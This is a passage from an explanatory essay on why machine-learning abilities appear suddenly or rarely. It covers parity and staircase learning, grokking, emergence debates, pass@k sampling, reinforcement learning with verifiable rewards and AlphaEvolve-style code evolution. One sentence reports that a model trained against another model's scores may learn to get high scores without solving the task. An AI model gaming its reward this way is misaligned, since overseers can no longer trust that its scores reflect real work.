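They also analysed a simplified network that shows why the visible improvement comes so late. It divides the bits into k groups with one hidden position in each, and multiplies together k weighted sums. The weight on each hidden position grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 such weights. With three groups, and all weights starting at 1, each of these weights v follows

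dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t)

The weight doubles in the first half of the time to t = 1 but reaches ten only after 90% of it. The irrelevant bits in each group add noise to its sum, about 32 in size for groups of 1,000. As a result, accuracy passes 51% only after about 91% of the time, then reaches 99% with more than 1% of the time left. The same equation governs the weights throughout, so no single moment of discovery separates the slow phase from the fast one.

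Someone watching the weights could therefore have known that the network was learning something, but could not have predicted when accuracy would rise, because Barak and colleagues did not try to model how the measure changes over time.

### Staircases

Sparse parity is hard because its only signal involves all the hidden bits together. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compared such functions with others that contain simpler parts. With bits of +1 and −1 again, two of their examples are

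z1z2z3z4

and

z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4

The single product z1z2z3z4 and the sum z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4, called a *staircase*, depend on the same four bits out of d. In the staircase, z1 correlates with the answer by itself, so the network finds it quickly. Once the network uses z1, the term z1z2 makes z2 easy to find, and the network finds z3 and z4 in the same way. The network needs on the order of d steps to learn the staircase and d³ to learn the single product. For 100 bits, ignoring constant factors, that is a hundred steps compared with a million.

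Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by *leap complexity*. A function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 4 for the single product and 1 for the staircase. For z1 + z1z2z3 it is 2, because the second term adds two new bits. The number of steps needed to learn a function with leap L grows as d^(L−1), or as d if L is 1.

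Adding a term to the target can greatly shorten the search. The product of eight bits has a leap of 8, so with 100 bits, learning it takes on the order of 10^14 steps. If the target also includes the product of the first four of those bits, the leap falls to 4 and training takes about 10^6 steps. At a million steps per second, that reduces the training time from about three years to one second. The network still has to learn the same product of eight bits, but it can now find them in two groups of four, so the search times for the two groups add instead of multiplying. Clicks from groups of dials help the burglar in Simon's safe example for the same reason.

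Learning a function with several leaps can still look sudden. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on 100-bit inputs, with a target made of four terms containing 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. Each later term included all the bits of the one before and added four or five new ones. Because the network had to find each group of new bits together, the error fell in separate drops with plateaus between them.

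The general rule for training time is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks, a restricted class of functions and a modified training procedure, excluding some special combinations of coefficients. The theory also doesn't establish how often real data contain staircases. Language probably has many, since a network can learn common words before grammar and grammar before arguments, but nobody has calculated the leap of a task such as writing a proof.

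Researchers can add intermediate steps when the data lack them. For parity, the natural steps are the running results, which are the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each depends only on the previous result and one new bit. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) uses these running results as a series of practice tasks. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a schedule where a network first learns to write out all the running results and then has to work with fewer and fewer of them. As with the rewards in Avida, someone has to know useful intermediate steps in advance.

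### Grokking

Networks sometimes learn their training examples long before they can answer new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found this in networks trained on small artificial datasets. Accuracy on new examples stayed at chance well after the network had memorised the training examples, then rose to 100%. This took more training when the dataset was smaller.

Barak and colleagues reproduced grokking with sparse parity by reusing a limited set of examples. The delay almost disappeared when there were many examples, and the network never learned the rule when there were too few. Increasing *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, helped the network learn the rule from fewer examples, but too much prevented learning.

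In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) offered an explanation based on the overall size of the weights. The loss on training examples is low whenever the weights are large enough, but the loss on new examples is low only when their size is in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training examples but fail on new ones until its weights have slowly shrunk into that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from the artificial datasets where it was first seen.

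If the delay can be added and removed in this way, it depends partly on the training set-up, not just on the task. This also suggests tracking the size of the weights, which changes during the delay while accuracy is already perfect on the training examples and still at chance on new ones.

### Abilities that appear with scale

The jumps described so far happen during one training run. Researchers have also debated jumps between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

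In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. As in the earlier ten-step example, small gains at each step multiply. A model with accuracy p on each of 20 independent steps gets all of them right with probability p^20:

| Accuracy per step | All 20 steps right | Average number of wrong steps | Test questions per expected success |
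|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004% | 8 | 27,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 | 1,250 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 | 87 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 | 3 |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.8 to 0.95, full success goes from about 1% to 36%, while the average number of wrong steps falls from four to one. The last column shows that a model with 70% accuracy per step would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, as would a model with no ability.

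Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the full answer jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong symbols, the improvement was gradual, and with more test questions even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give credit only for exactly matching the right answer or for picking the right multiple-choice option. That percentage would mean less if most of the tests used those scores anyway. Rescoring the same answers is better evidence, because only the scoring method changed.

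A jump explained this way may still matter. A company that needs all 20 steps of a calculation to be right gets little from a model that succeeds 1% of the time and a good deal from one that succeeds 36% of the time. The reply shows that such a change can be predictable from accuracy per step, but it doesn't show that the change is unimportant. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

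### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some later results do not fit the metric explanation. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and a more gradual score would not remove that requirement.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance plays a large part in whether a network learns a task. They trained hundreds of small networks of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their *random seed*, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. As network size increased, the share of successes grew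 gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

Most studies of scaling train only one network per size. If the chance of success were 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four sizes, a typical series of single runs would be two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a threshold. Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they used a continuous score, the network's largest error on any symbol.

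They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting part of it and training it further on news articles and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the 80 runs formed two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. Every run of a model three times as large scored about 25% or higher. The clusters largely separated models that had learned to answer in the required format from models that had not, so they are weak evidence of sudden gains in reasoning.

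Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the internals of the Pythia language models, which have saved copies from many points in training. They used ten random seeds for each of five model sizes. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In the models that learned this task, the probability given to the correct next symbol stayed very low and then jumped, at a time that varied with the seed. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some smaller ones never did.

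The jump coincided with a change in the model's *attention heads*, the parts that select which earlier symbols to use. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the model just before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability. They also trained a small network to compute many parities at once, each of three bits out of 16. It learned them abruptly, one at a time. When they steered its attention towards the right bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the search for the right inputs had caused the plateau.

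These results show that a continuous score does not always remove a jump. They cover only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The saved copies are up to 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step run, so "abrupt" here means within about 0.7% of training.

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even when training includes many such jumps, because the loss is averaged over all the training text and a jump in one small skill hardly changes it. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method that splits the loss into groups of examples that improve together. On arithmetic and English text, the method revealed breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

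### What would have given warning

The jumps in arithmetic were the easiest to foresee, because scoring individual digits or adding thousands of test questions would have shown the smaller GPT-3 models improving. For the addition networks in Zhao and colleagues' study, the useful measurement is the share of runs that succeed across many random seeds. Below a certain network size, however, this share doesn't indicate that a jump is coming, because one-layer networks never succeeded at the longer sums.

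The attention patterns in the Pythia models are less useful as an advance warning, because Baherwani and colleagues identified the important heads by comparing the model before and after the jump. A forecaster would need another model that had already acquired the ability, or a good guess about which pattern to look for.

Extra training on a task can provide an earlier signal that an ability will emerge. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that, with this training, weaker models begin to improve on school mathematics problems and exam questions, while models of the same quality without it still score near chance. With more training data, the improvement begins in even weaker models. The paper uses this pattern to estimate when the ability will appear without extra training. The method works only for abilities that someone has thought to test and has examples of.

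General forecasts from scale are less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that 28 did not follow a regular trend. Only some of those showed breakthroughs. On others, performance was noisy, had no trend or got worse with scale. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a model's loss in its initial training tracks its abilities well, even across different designs, if the training data stay the same. Developers often change the data between models, which makes this less useful for forecasting. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting particular abilities as a challenge, even with carefully chosen metrics.

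Some gains require no new training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Measuring the training loss would not have revealed this improvement, because the weights did not change, so someone had to try the prompt to discover it. The report also notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and do not yet know whether newer forecasting methods will help.

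## Rare correct answers in language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random using those probabilities, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Some correct answers turn up only once in thousands of attempts. Developers can look for them by asking repeatedly, or train the model to produce them more often.

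### Ten thousand attempts

The standard measure of repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. Researchers also call it *coverage*. To estimate it, they generate N answers to a problem, count the C correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k answers would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

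Here "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items out of a.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. But the Pythia models solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

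The problems given to Gemma-2B must have differed greatly in difficulty. If its chance of solving each one had been 0.02% per attempt, 10,000 attempts per problem would have solved 86% of them instead of 7.1%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how this spread of difficulties affects coverage. On a single problem with success probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. Across a whole test, the unsolved share often shrinks only as a power law, k^(−b). The problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so the unsolved share depends on how many problems have a very small p. If the density of problems near p = 0 is C × p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/k is (C/b) × k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a density produces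 a power law with exponent b and that, under mild conditions, no other density does.

The table compares one problem with two imaginary tests:

| Attempts | Chance of failure on one problem with p = 5% | Unsolved share if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 (b = 1) | Unsolved share with many very hard problems (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 9% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^-21 % | 0.1% | 11% |

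In the last column, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both patterns with Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. With more attempts, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law across the whole set. Researchers can also forecast the power law's exponent by fitting the spread of success rates across problems. In simulated data, this took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the usual computing.

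### Sixty-eight open conjectures

A correct answer among 10,000 is useful only if someone can recognise it. When Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.4% with 10,000. They then picked one answer per problem without knowing the solution, by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

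The rarer the correct answer, the more reliable the checker has to be. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is correct and the checker mistakenly accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. Ten thousand attempts then produce about one correct answer and ten wrong ones that pass the check.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test with a much stricter checker. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or made popular. All were open in August 2026, and Bloom considered them important and difficult. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the checker accepts only a proof of the exact statement and rejects tricks such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial or assuming the conclusion.

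Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised its total to five:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
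| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 every time within the fixed budget, so these were not rare successes. The other three needed more than $300 per success, so the larger budgets probably mattered as much as the repetition. One disproof of conjecture 1 came from the original run. Epoch AI had metered Astra at another model's lower prices, which let attempts run to about $550, and later excluded any success that cost over $300.

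Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after 172 attempts, or about three each. That is too few to judge any one conjecture, but 172 failures would be unlikely if the average chance of success per attempt were much above 2%. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 in the fixed-budget run. Some attempts may also have failed because proofs are hard to write in Lean. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

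Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. That total cannot be compared with Astra's five without knowing how many attempts OpenAI made. Adamczewski and Bloom had already complained that announcements of AI mathematics usually leave out the failures.

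### Training on the successes

Repeated sampling is single-step selection, because it leaves the model unchanged. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* changes the model's probabilities after every round, which makes the search cumulative. It often starts from a *base model*, one that has so far learned only to predict text. A common method, GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes G answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
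2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If two of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.125. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong one has about −0.38. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. *POPE* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which the model keeps improving on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

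If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer 56% of the time when p is 0.05 but only 0.16% of the time when p is 0.0001. On the harder problem, the model would need about 625 groups, on average, to produce a correct answer it could learn from. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every answer fails and the model's performance. A worse model will fail on more problems anyway, which weakens the correlation as evidence that these failures harm performance.

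### A plateau from one equation

A policy with a single adjustable number, θ, shows how long learning takes when success is rare. Suppose the model can give only a right answer or a wrong one, and gives the right one with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

Training moves θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward. The average reward is p, and its slope is p(1 − p), so

dθ/dt = p(1 − p)

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and therefore

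dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) enters twice because rare successes push θ only weakly, and because a push on θ barely moves p when p is small. Near zero the equation is almost dp/dt = p², which also governed the weights in Barak and colleagues' simplified parity network. Starting from p0, the solution is roughly

p = p0/(1 − p0·t)

so leaving the plateau takes time of order 1/p0.

A policy that starts with a success probability of p = 0.05 reaches 50% after about 25 units of time. One that starts at p = 0.0001 takes about 10,000 units. It stays below 1% for the first 9,900, then climbs from 1% to 90% in about 120.

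Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the start about four times faster for groups of 16, but the time still grows as 1/p0. Real networks also use the same weights for many problems, so training on easier ones can shorten the plateau.

Training could instead maximise the logarithm of p, which gives much more weight to improvements when p is tiny. The equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)², and p rises from 0.0001 to 0.5 in about 10 units of time instead of 10,000. This reduces the number of training steps, but the model still needs about 10,000 attempts, on average, to produce the first correct answer for training to reinforce.

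### Does training extend a model's reach?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find answers it could already reach in fewer attempts. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, mainly using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

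Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 then rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

The base models' higher coverage at large k could have come from lucky guesses, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems to check. In one set of 25 problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one correct argument. They also found that *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised coverage well above the base model's.

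Later evidence extends the finding to tasks where a model uses tools over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions. On a simulated shopping task, the largest Gemma-4 base model succeeded at least once in 128 attempts on over 85% of tasks, compared with 56% for the finished model. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model always solved from 0% to 26%, and the share it never solved from 12% to 44%.

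Oh and colleagues switched off the finished models' thinking mode and gave only the base models a software wrapper, though they found that the wrapper made finished models worse. The developers had also not fully disclosed their training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller test that compares checkpoints from reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B, and the base model again did better at 64 attempts. The paper calls the answer decisive, which is too strong for one pair of checkpoints.

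Other researchers report that training can reach new answers. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that ProRL, a method of prolonged training, extended what a model could do on letter puzzles where its base model did poorly. For a cleaner test, they built DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. In one family of problems, the model must write a program, in an invented language, that accepts robots carrying a certain pattern of coloured tape. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each, which puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000.

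Training with only a pass-or-fail reward failed. Sun and colleagues then tried rewarding the model for each test case its program passed before switching to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all 100 test puzzles. Sun and colleagues say that the model discovered the key strategy at the jump. They may be right, but the one-parameter policy produces the same curve without discovering anything, so the curve alone is poor evidence of when the strategy appeared.

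The 2026 reports of new abilities vary in strength:

- *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and its best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from 16. Sixteen is a small number here, because many of the base models in Yue and colleagues' study caught up only with tens or hundreds of attempts.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but only sharpened a model that had first studied worked solutions. The same doubt about small k applies.
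- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method approximates the logarithmic objective above, solved three problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained one solved. Three problems are few, but the comparison allowed a large number of attempts.
- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over five starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, their model first studied a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability.

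Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so no answer is impossible. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that training mostly promotes tokens that the base model already considered plausible, and describes this as selection rather than invention. But if an answer depends on 20 tokens that each have a 30% chance, the base model produces all 20 about once in 30 billion attempts. If training raises each chance to 90%, the model produces them 12% of the time. Training that only promotes plausible tokens can therefore lead to answers that nobody would have found by sampling the base model.

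For ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward, the evidence so far favours Yue and colleagues. The clearest exceptions are DELTA and the experiment by Cai and colleagues, where the researchers supplied partial rewards or a teacher's solutions.

### Raising the odds first

Partial rewards distinguish between failures, like the clicks of Simon's safe. In DELTA, a program that passes seven test cases out of ten scores higher than one that passes two, so a group of 16 failures can still have different rewards. The test-case reward alone stopped producing gains after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test, but complete solutions were by then common enough for training to switch to a pass-or-fail reward. On a harder family of puzzles, the same initial training on the test-case reward never produced a complete solution.

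Some partial rewards are calculated from how often the model succeeds, so they give no signal when it never does. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested methods that score an intermediate step by how often the model goes on to finish correctly from there. If it never does, every step scores zero. With all four methods in the study, the model learned nothing on a task that it never solved, but the methods worked on a task that it solved about 20% of the time at the start. Using another model to score the steps avoids this problem, but according to *VeriGate* (2026), the trained model may learn to get high scores without solving the task.

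Training on easier problems can also help a model solve a harder one if the problems are similar. Sun and colleagues trained a model on basic puzzles and then on one of two families of intermediate puzzles, which were about equally difficult. The pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete success on the tape puzzles, which also require finding patterns, but the puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

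Another way to make a problem easier is to give the model the beginning of a solution, as in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026). If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, it completes all ten about once in 10,000 attempts. Given the first seven steps, it completes the rest 6.4% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from under 0.2% to about 65%. The model still has to learn the early steps, so training has to gradually give it less of the solution.

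Better pretraining improves every step at once. If a new base model gets each of the ten steps right 74% of the time instead of 40%, its chance of completing the solution rises from about 0.01% to 5%. In the one-parameter policy, this cuts the time needed to reach a 50% success rate from 10,000 units to 25. The same training procedure could therefore fail on one generation of models and quickly succeed on the next, even though each step improved only moderately.

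### Random changes to the weights

Reinforcement learning varies a model's answers. *Evolution strategies* vary its weights, and need no gradients. Each round makes N copies of the model, adds small random changes to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on a set of problems. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

new weights = old weights + (α/N) × Σ (score i − average score) × change i

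where α sets the size of the step. Many researchers had assumed that random changes would be hopeless in a space with billions of dimensions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that the method can train all the weights of models with billions of parameters.

Gan and Isola (2026) used single-step selection in *Neural Thickets*. Their method, RandOpt, makes many randomly changed copies of a pretrained model in a single round, keeps the best-scoring ones and has them vote on each answer. With 5,000 copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, it was competitive with GRPO and evolution strategies on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The other methods also got several attempts and a majority vote, so the voting alone does not explain the result. However, *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural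 Thickets?* (2026) notes that RandOpt has to run all the chosen copies for every question.

Picking the best of 5,000 independent tries supplies at most about 12 bits of selection, so RandOpt can work only if useful changes are fairly common around the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola found that they become more common as models get larger. Around small models they are so rare that finding them requires a method that builds on earlier steps. Both RandOpt and evolution strategies still need a score that separates better copies from worse ones, so neither can make progress when every copy fails every problem.

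## Language models as the source of variation

A language model can also supply the variation in an evolutionary algorithm. The candidates are computer programs, and the model rewrites earlier ones, whereas older algorithms changed them at random. The model's weights stay fixed, so progress can accumulate only in the stored programs.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023 and tried it on the *cap set problem*, which is to find the largest set of grid points with no three on a line. Each point in the grid has n coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. With eight coordinates, the grid has 6,561 points. The largest known set had 496 points before FunSearch found one with 512.

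It did so indirectly, by evolving a short function that gives each point a priority. A program written by the researchers then went through the points in order of priority and added every point that did not complete a line. In each prompt, the language model received two earlier versions of the function and a request for an improved one. Only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set, so the researchers still needed to repeat the whole evolutionary process many times. Ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of finding it.

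Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at Google DeepMind, explains in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that FunSearch needed a human-written template and a very large number of tests. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), needs fewer tests and can work on much larger pieces of code, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. A user gives it instructions, a starting program and an *evaluator*, which is code that scores any candidate. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

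1. It picks earlier programs from its database, using islands and MAP-Elites to balance high scores against variety.
2. It combines them with the instructions to make a prompt.
3. Language models write changed versions of the code.
4. A computer compiles and runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, where they can become parents.

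In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compare the language model to mutation and the evaluator to a fitness function.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results in mathematics and in the company's own computing. Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49 multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, and AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48. It was also tested on more than 50 open problems, matching the best known solution in about 75% of them and improving on it in 20%. One improvement concerned the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known figure from 592 to 593.

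A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one matrix calculation in the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation takes up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. Optimising such a calculation took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of work by expert engineers. Google DeepMind (2026) later credited AlphaEvolve with circuits for its Willow quantum processor that have a tenth of the error of earlier ones. All these figures come from Google.

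### What a trained model adds

Random edits to a program usually break it. Suppose a program needs one particular new line of 40 characters. Someone typing at random on a keyboard with 95 characters would produce it about once in 10^79 attempts, a rarity of 263 bits. A language model might write the same line in 12 tokens. If it gives each token a 40% chance, it produces the line about once in 60,000 attempts, a rarity of 16 bits.

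Older evolutionary systems for code are a stronger baseline for language models than random typing, because they swap whole expressions, so most of the programs they produce at least run. But they choose the replacement without regard to the program's purpose, whereas a model trained on a great deal of code can suggest a suitable optimisation method for a packing problem on its first attempt. The same training may also mean that the model almost never proposes a program very unlike what people have written.

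The proposal distribution also depends on the prompt. If the prompt contains a good program, the model is likely to write a variant of it. Otherwise, every attempt starts from scratch, and the search amounts to best-of-N. Evolution helps if showing the model good programs leads to better results than spending the same money on fresh attempts.

Researchers have to compare evolution directly with independent sampling to measure the advantage of cumulative selection, because a system that always builds on its earlier programs produces a long ancestry whether or not a shorter route existed. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result, for example, took 15 mutations, including changes to the optimiser, the starting weights and the loss function. If each change had a one-in-ten chance per proposal, making all of them at once would take about 10^15 proposals, while making them one after another would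 take about 150. But this comparison assumes that all 15 changes were necessary, which the ancestry doesn't show.

### Twenty dollars per problem

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made this comparison on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. They could not run AlphaEvolve, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models with a budget of $20 per problem.

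One of the two simple methods repeatedly prompts the model for a program and keeps the best. The other works in generations of 20 programs. From the second generation on, each prompt includes three programs drawn at random from those in the previous generation that ran without errors. After ten generations, the method restarts from scratch.

The independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential ones did so on six. Two of the successes were ties in each case. Four of the problems show the range of results:

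| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spreading 11 points in a triangle (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

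AlphaEvolve's results are only a reference point here, because its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

Gideoni and colleagues drew at most 2,000 independent samples per problem, so selection could supply no more than 11 bits of information. Where these samples equalled ShinkaEvolve's result, programs of that quality were probably not much rarer than one in 2,000 among the model's outputs, because the model's training had already done most of the narrowing of the search.

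This is strong evidence that these problems don't need elaborate evolution, but weaker evidence against cumulative selection in general. Each program could run for up to five minutes, and some programs use that time to search for a good arrangement by adjusting the numbers bit by bit. A single sample can therefore contain a long cumulative search by ordinary code. The sequential method also showed the scores to the model, which could then build on the best of the three, although it ignored the scores when choosing parents.

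Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of cost, so luck may explain some of the individual differences. Results on other tasks were mixed. On ten programming contest tasks with 50 programs each, independent and sequential sampling both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system made for such competitions, on only two, and sequential sampling did so on six. Earlier attempts seem more useful in these competitions, although all the methods had to correct their own errors before most of their programs would run.

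Developers do not always include simple methods of this kind in their comparisons. According to *CodeEvolve* (2025), the system of that name beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with equal budgets. All three systems are evolutionary, so the result does not show how well independent sampling would have done with the same budget.

### Choosing the luckiest candidate

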